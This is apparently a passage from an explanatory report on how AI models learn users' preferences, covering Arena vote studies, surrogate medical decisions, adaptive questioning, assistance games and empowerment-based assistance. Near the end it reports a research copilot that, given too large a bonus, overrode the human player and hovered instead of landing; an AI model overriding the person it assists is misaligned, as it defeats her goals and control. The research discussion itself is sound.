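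The reasons also differ in how much else the assistant needs to learn about her. If she has an allergy, general knowledge covers most of it, because nearly everyone wants to avoid a dangerous reaction and the facts about ingredients don't depend on her opinions. If she objects to killing animals, the assistant needs to know how far her objection extends, such as whether it covers fish or a second-hand leather bag. Other people's moral views are a poor guide, since many vegetarians wear leather shoes. If she simply dislikes meat, only she can say whether a realistic plant burger is too much like meat for her.

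So the assistant can't tell whether her wish reflects a shared value or an individual taste until it knows her reason, and it can't reliably infer that from her orders. It could ask, and if she says she just can't stand the texture of meat, it can buy her the sweets.

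## How much knowing the user improves the answer

Asking a user about gelatine takes a few seconds and gets one purchase right. Measuring the benefit across everything she asks requires comparing the answers she gets from an assistant that knows her with those from one that doesn't. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates this difference from votes on Arena, a website where people compare AI models.

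### From votes to tastes

On Arena, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two randomly chosen models. She can pick either answer, call it a tie or reject both, and the site shows which models wrote them only after she votes. Fradkin and colleagues used 128,317 of these comparisons, all in English, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. The models had no information about the user beyond her prompt.

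For each answer, Fradkin and colleagues recorded thirteen features of style, including length, tables, emoji, links and how cautious the wording was. They had a language model score the answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. They then modelled the answer's *utility*, a number for how much a particular user likes it, roughly like this:

utility = tastes · style + model − w · L(s)

The first term multiplies each style feature by how much this user likes it and adds up the results. The second covers any other reason one model's answers are preferred to another's, including this user's liking for certain kinds of model. In the third, s is the accuracy score, L(s) is what the average user loses when an answer scores s instead of 10, and w is the weight this user puts on accuracy. The user's tastes and w also vary with the prompt. For example, accuracy counts for less on prompts where long, heavily formatted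 answers tend to win.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in utility into a win rate. Here it uses utilities instead of a reward model's scores and excludes cases where the user rejects both answers. A difference of 0 gives a win rate of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

Suppose two answers are alike except that the first scores 10 for accuracy and has no table, while the second scores 7 and has one. For the average user, the lower accuracy reduces the log-odds of picking the second answer by 0.29 and the table raises them by 0.16, so she picks it 47% of the time. For a user whose liking for tables is one standard deviation above average, the table raises the log-odds by 0.94, so she picks the second answer 66% of the time.

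### What users agreed on and where they split

Accuracy had the largest effect on the average user's choices, mainly because people avoided very bad answers. If two answers had the same style and came from the same model, the average user had a 73% chance of picking one that scored 7 for accuracy over one that scored 3, and would almost never pick one that scored 0. The chance of picking a perfect answer over one that scored 7 was only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other was chosen 60% of the time, so that much extra length helped an answer more than raising its accuracy from 7 to a perfect score.

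Most users liked longer answers, and Fradkin and colleagues estimate that only 9% preferred shorter ones. Users were much more evenly split on tables and emoji. The average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, but 42% preferred one without, and 46% disliked emoji. Users were most divided on links. The average preference was close to zero, but many users had a clear preference for or against them.

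An estimated 16% of users gave judged accuracy no weight, but that figure depends partly on an assumption. Fradkin and colleagues did not allow the weight to be negative, and when they dropped that restriction, a model in which 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers fitted the data just as well. The judge also made mistakes. When a second language model scored a sample of the answers, the two agreed on whether accuracy was low, middling or high about 81% of the time, but the second rated only 46% of the first one's middling answers as middling. In the data, users who rightly ignore a wrong score look the same as users who don't care about accuracy, and so do users who care but can't spot the errors, like the people in the PRISM conversations who picked the reply with the most mistakes.

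### Choosing answers for simulated users

Fradkin and colleagues then asked how much better off people would be if a system chose answers to suit them. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and created 1,000 simulated users by drawing tastes at random from the distribution they had estimated. They compared each way of choosing answers with giving everyone the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility.

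| What the system uses | What it does | Answers generated per request | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Picks the answer the average user would like best | 10 | 54% |
| The user's tastes | Gives each user one model for everything | 1 | 55% |
| The prompt and the user's tastes | Picks the answer this user would like best | 10 | 65% |
| The prompt and the user's tastes, put into words | Adds instructions about style to Gemini's prompt | 1 | 68% |

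The last result comes from only 100 of the prompts and 100 simulated users, for whom the system in the third row again won 65% of the time. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over Gemini's standard answer. In 29% of cases the personalised system chose that standard answer, which counts as half a win. When it chose a different one, the user preferred that answer 71% of the time.

Choosing an answer by the prompt alone gained 0.25 units of utility on average, and choosing by both the prompt and the user gained 0.81. Knowing the user added 0.56, or 69% of the total. That share depends on the order in which the information is added. Knowing only the user's tastes, before seeing any answers, gained 30% of the total, which would leave 70% for the prompt and the answers. Each kind of information is more useful when combined with the other. For example, a system that knows a user hates tables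 can help her much more once it can see which of the ten answers contain one.

Knowing the user's tastes also helps when all the answers come from one model. Fradkin and colleagues had Gemini write ten answers to each prompt and chose among them by the user's tastes. The gain was 0.55, about two thirds of the gain from using ten different models. One assistant that varies its answers can therefore suit many kinds of user, as long as there is a way to pick the right answer for each.

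An even easier method was to write each simulated user's strongest tastes as one to four instructions, such as to keep the answer short or leave out emoji. The resulting answers won 68% of the time with the users they were meant for, but did no better than ordinary answers when Fradkin and colleagues scored them by the average user's tastes. So the instructions didn't simply make Gemini better for everybody. However, 42% of the gain for the intended users came from links, and the model of users' tastes counts links in an answer's favor whether or not they work. If links were worth nothing to anyone, the instructions would win 61% of the time and choosing among ten models would win 64%.

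### Forty choices

No real system starts out knowing a user's tastes, so Fradkin and colleagues simulated one that learned them. It began with a *population prior*, an estimate of a new user's tastes based on people in general. In each round, it showed the simulated user two answers to a new prompt, one from the model that currently seemed best for her and one from another model chosen at random. After she chose, it updated its estimate by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to tastes that made her choice likely.

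Each choice a user makes between two answers reveals little about her preferences. Suppose one answer has a table and the other doesn't. The 42% of users who dislike tables pick the answer without one 60% of the time, while everyone else picks it 40% of the time. If a new user picks the answer without a table, the chance that she dislikes tables rises from 42% to 52%. If she does it again, the chance rises to 62%. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so her choice may have nothing to do with the table.

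After 10 choices, the simulated system had closed 29% of the gap between a system that used only the prompt and one that also used the user's known tastes. After 40 choices, it had closed 58% of the gap and beat Gemini's standard answer 60% of the time. When Fradkin and colleagues turned tastes learned from 40 choices into written instructions for Gemini, they got 63% of the gain that known tastes had produced.

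### Would the same user choose the same way tomorrow?

The simulation assumes that a user who dislikes tables today will dislike them next week. The votes can't confirm this, because Arena links only some of them to the same person, mostly within one sitting, and the analysis treats every vote as separate. The votes would look the same whether 42% of users always dislike tables or every user dislikes them on 42% of occasions, depending on their mood or how rushed they are. A user's past choices would help predict the next one only in the first case.

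Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and an earlier result makes it a serious worry. Eldagla and colleagues could trace votes to individual users, but a new user's own choices never improved their predictions. Their method may have missed tastes as narrow as a dislike of emoji. Still, they tested real people's repeated choices, while the 58% comes from simulated people whose tastes couldn't change.

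The same model of users' tastes supplied each user's preferences to the system and then scored its answers, so a mistake about whether a user likes links, for instance, would raise the score instead of lowering it. The 68% remains a prediction, because no users voted on the personalised answers behind it. The people who compared answers written with and without memories from their ChatGPT histories showed no clear preference for the personalised ones, though those memories may matter less to most answers than knowing whether the user likes short ones.

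Arena's users also enjoy comparing chatbots. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and Fradkin and colleagues expect the exact gains to go out of date, so they treat their method as the lasting contribution. Newer models make fewer errors, so style may now decide more votes. Newer models may also follow a user's wishes so readily that choosing among them helps less.

### What the votes can and cannot measure

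A vote on Arena records which answer a user preferred just after reading it, not whether her code ran or her headache went away. When given users' tastes, the system picked models that averaged 63 on an index of test scores, compared with 70 for Gemini, so users would often prefer an answer from a model that does worse on tests. For simulated users who gave accuracy no weight, the system ignored accuracy when choosing an answer. An assistant that kept accuracy the same for everyone, as Gârbacea wants, would give up any gain from indulging those users. The loss might be small, since changes in accuracy contributed little to the gain from written instructions.

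The measured gains also concern tastes much more than values. Suppose the user who could be promoted to a job far from her elderly father asks Arena whether to take it, and one answer tells her to go while the other tells her to stay. If both answers come from the same model and have the same length, format, tone and accuracy score, the formula gives them the same utility, whatever she thinks she owes her father. The written instructions couldn't have helped with her question either, because they were all about style.

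Users' liking for certain kinds of model might still reflect differences in their values. For example, Fradkin and colleagues let users differ in how much they liked models that reason at length before answering. Such differences alone changed which model was best for 47% of users, compared with 27% for differences over style alone. Some users may have preferred the advice these reasoning models gave and others found it fussy, but the votes don't record why. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested advice on conflicts between values, but not whether users liked it.

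### How well relatives know a patient

Medical researchers have spent decades testing whether people who know someone well can predict a choice that involves her values. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask a *surrogate*, who is a relative or someone else the patient named, what she would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers describe imaginary situations to a patient who can still decide for herself and ask whether she would want a treatment such as a ventilator. They separately ask the surrogate to predict her answer.

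*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes with her did no better than those who hadn't.

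*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies about dementia, found a similar median accuracy of 71%, but its evidence on conversation is more encouraging. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences with her were considerably more accurate, and in a 1997 study surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values. Talking may therefore help in some circumstances, although people who have lived together for decades evidently still leave much about ventilators undiscussed.

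### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates' predictions of patients' treatment choices with those of a simple rule. The rule was based on surveys showing that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a small chance of an acceptable life, and that most would refuse it if it would leave them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. It predicted that patients would want treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of keeping or regaining those abilities, and would otherwise refuse it. When a scenario gave no figures, the prediction depended on whether the scenario described the outlook in hopeful or discouraging terms.

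The rule predicted 78.5% of patients' choices correctly, and surrogates predicted 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier, since Shalowitz and colleagues had to leave out health states for which they had no survey data. The rule might do much worse on those, so the comparison doesn't show that it is as accurate as surrogates in all scenarios.

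A rule that always predicts the majority's choice is right for everyone who agrees with the majority. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Guessing "no" for everyone would therefore be right for three-quarters of them, and a relative's knowledge could improve the prediction only for the remaining quarter. Since the rule and the surrogates were equally accurate overall, the surrogates must have been wrong about as often as they were right when they departed from the majority view.

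An assistant that assumes every user prefers an answer with a table is right for 58% of them, and one that assumes every user prefers emoji is right for 54%. General knowledge about people therefore predicts whether someone wants to be revived from a hopeless coma better than it predicts how they like answers formatted. Mistakes about medical treatment are far more serious, because a user can ignore an unwanted table, but Malette could not undo the blood transfusion she received while unconscious.

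### Predictors that use personal data

More recent work tries to predict patients' wishes better than relatives or general rules do. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information typically found in medical records, and a third used richer information about individual preferences. All three, including the one limited to demographic facts, were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

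In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, some of a patient's past choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. The treatments differed in expected survival, cost and side effects. With 5 past choices, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With 10 it was right 64% of the time, and with 28 about 70%. The 50 patients were synthetic, but Cheng and colleagues generated them from the answers of real people who had had cancer.

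So many of these figures may lie near 70% by coincidence, since the studies asked different questions. But patients changing their minds would limit any predictor's accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed the same over time, but a significant minority changed theirs unexpectedly. A relative who remembers exactly what such a patient said last year may still be wrong about what she wants now.

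Some critics object to population-based predictors even when they are accurate. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the complaint that such a prediction doesn't respect the patient, because it rests on what similar people want rather than on her own values and reasons. On this view, a doctor who withholds antibiotics from a patient because 90% of people like her would refuse them has treated her as a member of a group, even if she would have refused them herself.

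To meet this objection, Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on text and other data by or about the individual patient. They have not finished or formally tested their prototype, so its accuracy is not yet known. Accuracy would also be hard to check in real cases, because a patient who dies can't confirm the prediction and one who recovers may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues would test the model as researchers test surrogates, by presenting imaginary situations to people who can still answer.

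Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model would add nothing. If the patient's messages show what she wanted, people can read them in context. If they don't, the model can at best infer her wishes from what similar people want, but its answer will read as if it were her own. Malette's card is a clear example of the first case, because a nurse could learn her wishes just by reading it.

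Many patients leave indirect evidence of their wishes. A woman who never said whether she would want a ventilator may have written to her sister for months about their mother's last weeks on one. If Marchegiani is right, reading those messages would reveal more than questioning a model trained on them, but somebody would have to find the messages before the doctor needed an answer.

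## Learning a new user's preferences from what people have in common

An assistant has no earlier messages from a new user to learn from. Designers of recommendation systems call this the *cold-start problem*. A shop, for example, has to suggest something to customers who have never bought anything there. The usual solution is to start from a population prior, an estimate based on other people's preferences, and correct it as the user answers questions or makes choices. The simulated system that Fradkin and colleagues tested on Arena did this, and it still had a good deal to learn after 40 choices. Few people would make that many choices, so other researchers have tried to learn more from a few questions.

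### One answer, two preferences

Suppose 60% of people want detailed explanations. Of those, 80% also want worked examples, compared with 30% of everyone else. Overall, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of people want worked examples, so an assistant should start by assuming a 60% chance that a new user wants them. It then asks her whether she wants detail. If she says yes, the chance that she wants examples rises to 80%, and if she says no, it falls to 30%, even though she hasn't mentioned examples.

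Bayes' rule also works in the other direction. If she begins by asking for an example, the chance that she wants detail is

P(detail | examples) = P(examples | detail) × P(detail) / P(examples) = 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 80%.

An assistant that asks users no questions does best by giving everyone examples, which suits 60% of them. If it instead asks whether they want detail, and gives examples only to those who say yes, it suits 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 76%.

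The improvement comes entirely from the correlation between the two preferences. Suppose half of all users like emoji, whatever else they like. The assistant is then less sure about emoji than about detail, but asking about detail is still more useful because the answer also improves its guess about examples. With no questions, the assistant can expect to guess 1.7 of the three preferences correctly. Asking about emoji raises this to 2.2, and asking about detail raises it to 2.26.

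### Five questions from CAPE

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to many preferences at once. In its example, two people ask how to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail, and the other is a patient who wants plain instructions. Neither states this preference, so the paper's method, CAPE, has to determine it.

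Before it meets anyone, CAPE learns from complete profiles of other users, who have rated things like humour or formal definitions from 1 (avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer). It fits a formula for each preference:

predicted rating = β · z

Here z is a list of the ratings a user has given so far, and β is a list of learned weights that relate those ratings to the one CAPE is predicting. There are about 12,000 of these weights, compared with 8 billion in the language models that Bose and colleagues compared with CAPE.

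CAPE asks a new user five questions, one at a time. It picks each question to reduce its uncertainty about the user's preferences and updates its predictions after each answer. It then predicts the ratings it didn't ask for and passes the whole profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response. For example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving, and CAPE first asks each of them about conversational tone. One rates it 5, so CAPE asks him about humour next. The other rates it 1, so CAPE asks her about formal definitions, which she wants.

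Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with a language model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning: it tried sequences of questions and got a score at the end of each. In the table, 0% is how well a generic answer fits the user, and 100% is how well an answer written with the user's full profile does.

| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social situations | Common sense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
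| A language model told to ask good questions | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| The average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

To match CAPE's fit, the reinforcement learner needed 2.5 times as many questions in maths and 7 times as many in medicine. In the other two subjects it needed more than 15 times as many, because its fit after 15 questions was still worse than CAPE's after one. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the learner receiving only a single score at the end. There are about 1.9 million ways to choose and order five questions from 20, and one score gives little indication of which question helped. In maths, the learner ended up asking every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

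CAPE's five questions added only about five points to the 75.5% scored by an assistant that asked nothing and gave everyone what the average user wants. That assistant beat the reinforcement learner in three of the four subjects, so comparing CAPE with reinforcement learning overstates the value of its questions. Choosing the questions at random lowered the graders' scores by only about 0.01 on a five-point scale, as long as CAPE still used the answers to predict the other preferences. When Bose and colleagues removed the links between preferences, asking questions barely improved on the assistant that asked none.

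### Where the users came from

The users came from a test in *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) and were simulated by language models. Three models generated 100 characters based on items from a personality questionnaire, assigned each character preferences for each task, and wrote the marking schemes. A language model then played the user, giving short replies with no information beyond what was asked for, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Three human annotators checked which preferences were relevant in a sample of 20 scenarios, and agreed moderately well.

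CAPE learned how preferences go together in characters that language models invented. If those models associate liking humour with liking storytelling, their characters will show that pattern whether or not real people do, and a method that relies on such patterns will score well on them. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users are noisier and less consistent, and Eldagla and colleagues gained nothing from modelling real users individually.

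Li and colleagues also found that asking questions can make answers worse. They told 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to find out what the user wanted before answering. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the resulting answers fit the user less well than generic ones. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, although they had five turns, and Li and colleagues suspect the models then changed parts of the answer that had been fine. For instance, someone who says she is a beginner may want simpler words but not an answer half as long.

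### A prior from a language model

CAPE needs profiles of earlier users, which the developers of a new product don't have. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead get the population prior from a language model. They assume the model has learned enough about people from its training text to predict what a typical person would choose.

One of Arcanjo and colleagues' tests concerns a proposed high-speed underground railway in Switzerland. The language model reads a description of the choice between this railway, an ordinary train and a car, and sometimes a few facts about the traveller, such as that she is a commuter aged between 39 and 54 who normally travels second class. It estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc to her, so a train that takes 20 minutes longer has to be 10 francs cheaper to be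 equally attractive. Arcanjo and colleagues ask for amounts of money because the weights in a utility formula have no natural units, and a language model has no basis for estimating them directly. They convert the amounts into weights and put a range of uncertainty around each weight, so that the user's own choices can correct the estimates.

They tested the method on 100 real people from each of seven surveys. Most of the choices were hypothetical, but the London data recorded actual journeys. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted a person's choices before being updated on any of them.

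| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, no facts about the user | Language model, with facts | Model fitted to other people's choices, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London travel | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US buyers | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, Chinese buyers | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
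| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

When the language model was given facts about the user, its prior beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains slightly overstate the improvement, because they came from the travel surveys, where the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing. The model fitted to other people's choices still beat the language model's prior by about 6 to 16 points.

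The facts about the user raised accuracy in three surveys and lowered it in four. Most of these facts were demographic, and they were about as unreliable here as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests of advice. Arcanjo and colleagues conclude that the language model mainly contributes knowledge of the task, such as people's dislike of slow and expensive journeys. By a measure that penalises confident mistakes, this knowledge helped about as much as surveying 6 to 40 people. In three of the surveys, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. A language model's guess is therefore useful for a product's first few users, and for each user's first few requests.

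### When a question is worth asking

Every question interrupts the user, so the assistant has to decide when to stop asking and act. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The assistant should ask if this value outweighs the burden on the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

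If the answer would settle the matter, the value of a question is the chance of a wrong guess times the loss from a mistake. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and asking carries a loss of 1. If a mistake carries a loss of 10, acting now has an expected loss of 3, so the assistant should ask. If a mistake carries a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.6, so it should act without asking. A question has no value if its answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. For example, if both available restaurants are vegetarian, the assistant doesn't need to know why the user avoids meat.

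Users also give wrong answers, perhaps because they misread the question. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a version of the rule that accounts for this. The assistant should ask if its own chance of error is greater than the chance that the user's answer is wrong plus the burden of the question as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. If a mistake is 10 times as bad as a question, that fraction is 0.1. An assistant with a 30% chance of error should then ask a user whose answers are wrong 10% of the time, but not one whose answers are wrong 25% of the time.

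An assistant also has to detect when it lacks information about a user's preferences. In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check whether a user's profile covers the current request, and to ask the user if it doesn't. On conversations that had revealed too little about the user, the model was right 68% of the time, up from 35% before training.

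Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using a language model to estimate the probabilities. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 set-ups. But the researchers themselves set the value of a correct diagnosis at 10 and of a correct animal guess at 1. An assistant helping a stranger has to set such values itself.

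Suppose 2% of people who type "no meat" have an allergy, and a serious reaction is a thousand times as bad as an interruption. The expected harm from not asking is then 20 times the harm from interrupting, so the assistant should ask before booking the steakhouse. If it had data on how common allergies are but not on how much people mind ending up in hospital, it would probably not ask. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a serious reaction, so the assistant can assume a new user does too, but people differ in how much they mind being interrupted. A question that one user answers in a second may annoy another who is driving. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that looking for the answer elsewhere leaves the user's attention free for other tasks, so the assistant might check the restaurant's allergen list first.

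### Assistance games

The idea of an assistant that starts out uncertain about what its user wants and learns from her behavior comes largely from research on *assistance games*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard description of these games. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, but both know the prior, or how likely each possible set of preferences is. The robot always aims at whatever the human wants, much as in Christiano's *de dicto* reading of alignment. If it sees her reach for coffee every morning, it should conclude that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

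In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot starts out treating every split between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she makes two paperclips, the items she likes best, the robot learns only that she prefers paperclips. It estimates a paperclip's value at 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. She would do better to make one of each, as long as the robot takes this to mean that she has almost no preference. That loses her 0.04 on her own two items and gains her 3.2 on the robot's. The game therefore gives her a reason to teach the robot, as well as giving the robot a reason to learn.

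The robot's mistake about the two paperclips came from its prior, its initial belief about which goals are likely. If it had known that most people value paperclips and staples about equally, it would have made 50 of each. Recent work still relies on a prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that both players know the prior, as earlier papers did. Most early experiments had about ten possible goals, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to about 10^400, but the assistant still has to start with a prior over them.

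### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation lets us infer a person's preferences without a starting assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is then p(R). Their theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

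Suppose a woman orders the vegetable curry every Friday. She may like it, or she may reliably choose what she hates, which is the case that worried Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Under the theorem, she may also want nothing and just happen to order curry. All three explanations predict every order she will ever make, so watching her for another year wouldn't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning "wants curry and chooses well" into "hates curry and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has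 to include all the particular ways people go wrong.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. An assistant can't treat explanations of its user's behavior this way, because it has to act on them. If the woman likes the curry, the assistant should order more, and if she hates it, the assistant should help her stop.

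Asking her doesn't get around the theorem, because an answer is also behaviour. "I love curry" could come from somebody who always says the opposite of what she means. People dismiss that possibility because they assume that others mostly choose what they like and mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and infer that people must share them because people often agree about what someone else wants or where she has gone wrong. The theorem doesn't show that good assumptions are hard to find. Developers already build them in, for example when they use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the better option a higher chance of being chosen, or when CAPE treats a user's ratings as accurate reports of what she likes.

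An assistant can therefore begin without special knowledge of its user, but it needs to know how people's preferences tend to go together, how bad different mistakes are, and how choices relate to wants. This partly supports the view that an assistant can rely largely on shared knowledge. But much of that knowledge consists of facts about people rather than values, and a con artist uses the same facts to work out what a stranger wants to hear. Shared knowledge is also only a starting point, since somebody still has to find out whether this particular woman wants her curry hot.

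### Users the prior gets wrong

In the example about detail and worked examples, one in five of the users who want detail don't want examples, but the assistant gives them examples anyway. It can learn from their complaints, but it learns slowly when its prior is strong. Suppose only 5% of users dislike examples, and any one choice reflects a user's real taste 70% of the time. A user who dislikes examples has to choose against them four times in a row before the assistant's estimate that she dislikes them rises above 50%. If the prior had been 50%, one choice would have been enough. If the prior gives a preference zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence.

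This is how a prior can turn into a stereotype. An assistant might guess from a user's age that she wants simple language, and so explain back pain in basic terms to a retired anaesthetist. The guess may be right for most people her age, so good average results would hide the mistake. Bose and colleagues warn that population data can carry social biases, and that assistants may rely too heavily on inferred preferences. Like Gârbacea, they would let users see and correct such guesses.

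An assistant can also track how certain it is about a user's preferences. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe each user as a mixture of shared patterns, which might include a liking for brevity or formality. They attach more uncertainty to users who have made few or inconsistent choices. This makes the assistant less likely to draw firm conclusions from weak evidence, but it can still only mix patterns learned from other people, so a user with an unusual preference, such as wanting every answer in verse, will have to state it.

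## Helping without a model of what the user wants

An assistant that acts on guesses about what a user wants can get in her way if she has unusual preferences and hasn't stated them. Some researchers therefore want assistants to help without guessing, by widening the range of things she can do and leaving the choice to her. The idea resembles Rawls's primary goods, which are useful whatever a person's plans, but it grew out of robotics, where researchers have expressed it as a formula.

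### Counting what a person can change

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. For a person in situation s, the formula is

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is what she does over the next few steps, and S′ is the situation afterwards. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. I is *mutual information*, here how much learning what she did reduces an observer's uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways she could randomize among her possible actions. Her empowerment is high when many outcomes are possible and her actions determine which one happens.

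Suppose a woman stands on a grid with a heavy box on each of the four squares around her, and can try one step north, south, east or west. The boxes block every step, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If an assistant removes the northern box, she can either move north or stay put, and her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If all four boxes are gone, she can reach four different squares, and her empowerment is 2 bits. But if the floor is so icy that she slides in a random direction whatever she tries, her empowerment is 0 again.

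The calculation does not depend on where she wants to go. The assistant gains her the same one bit by clearing the eastern square even if her dinner is to the north.

### From locked doors to crowded kitchens

In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built assistants that try to raise a human's empowerment. In their opening example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal may wrongly settle on B. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

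They then simulated a person trapped by boxes that only the assistant could move. When four boxes surrounded her in the middle of the grid, the empowering assistant got her to her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements also never failed, and took 2.6 steps, when it was choosing between two possible goals and one of them was right. She reached her goal in 55% of trials when neither was right, and in 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant put a box on her goal. She stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, and the trial ran out of time. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring goals works better when the list of candidates is short and correct, and suggest combining the two methods.

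They also had 20 people play a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags with the help of a computer copilot. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also earned a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable. Neither copilot could see the flags, but both earned most of their reward for landing between them, so this test still relied partly on the user's goal. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground.

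The 2020 method estimated empowerment by simulating random actions, which doesn't work well in complicated settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with *effective empowerment*, which depends on how the person really behaves:

effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is her action at time t, s⁺ is a situation some random number of steps later, γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the distant future, and E is the average over how events might unfold. Suppose only the northern square is open and the woman on the grid tries all four directions equally often. Her next step is then worth 0.81 bits instead of 1. If she always walks north, it is worth 0, because her action never varies and an observer learns nothing from it. The measure therefore assigns zero power to someone who knows what she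 wants and does it every time.

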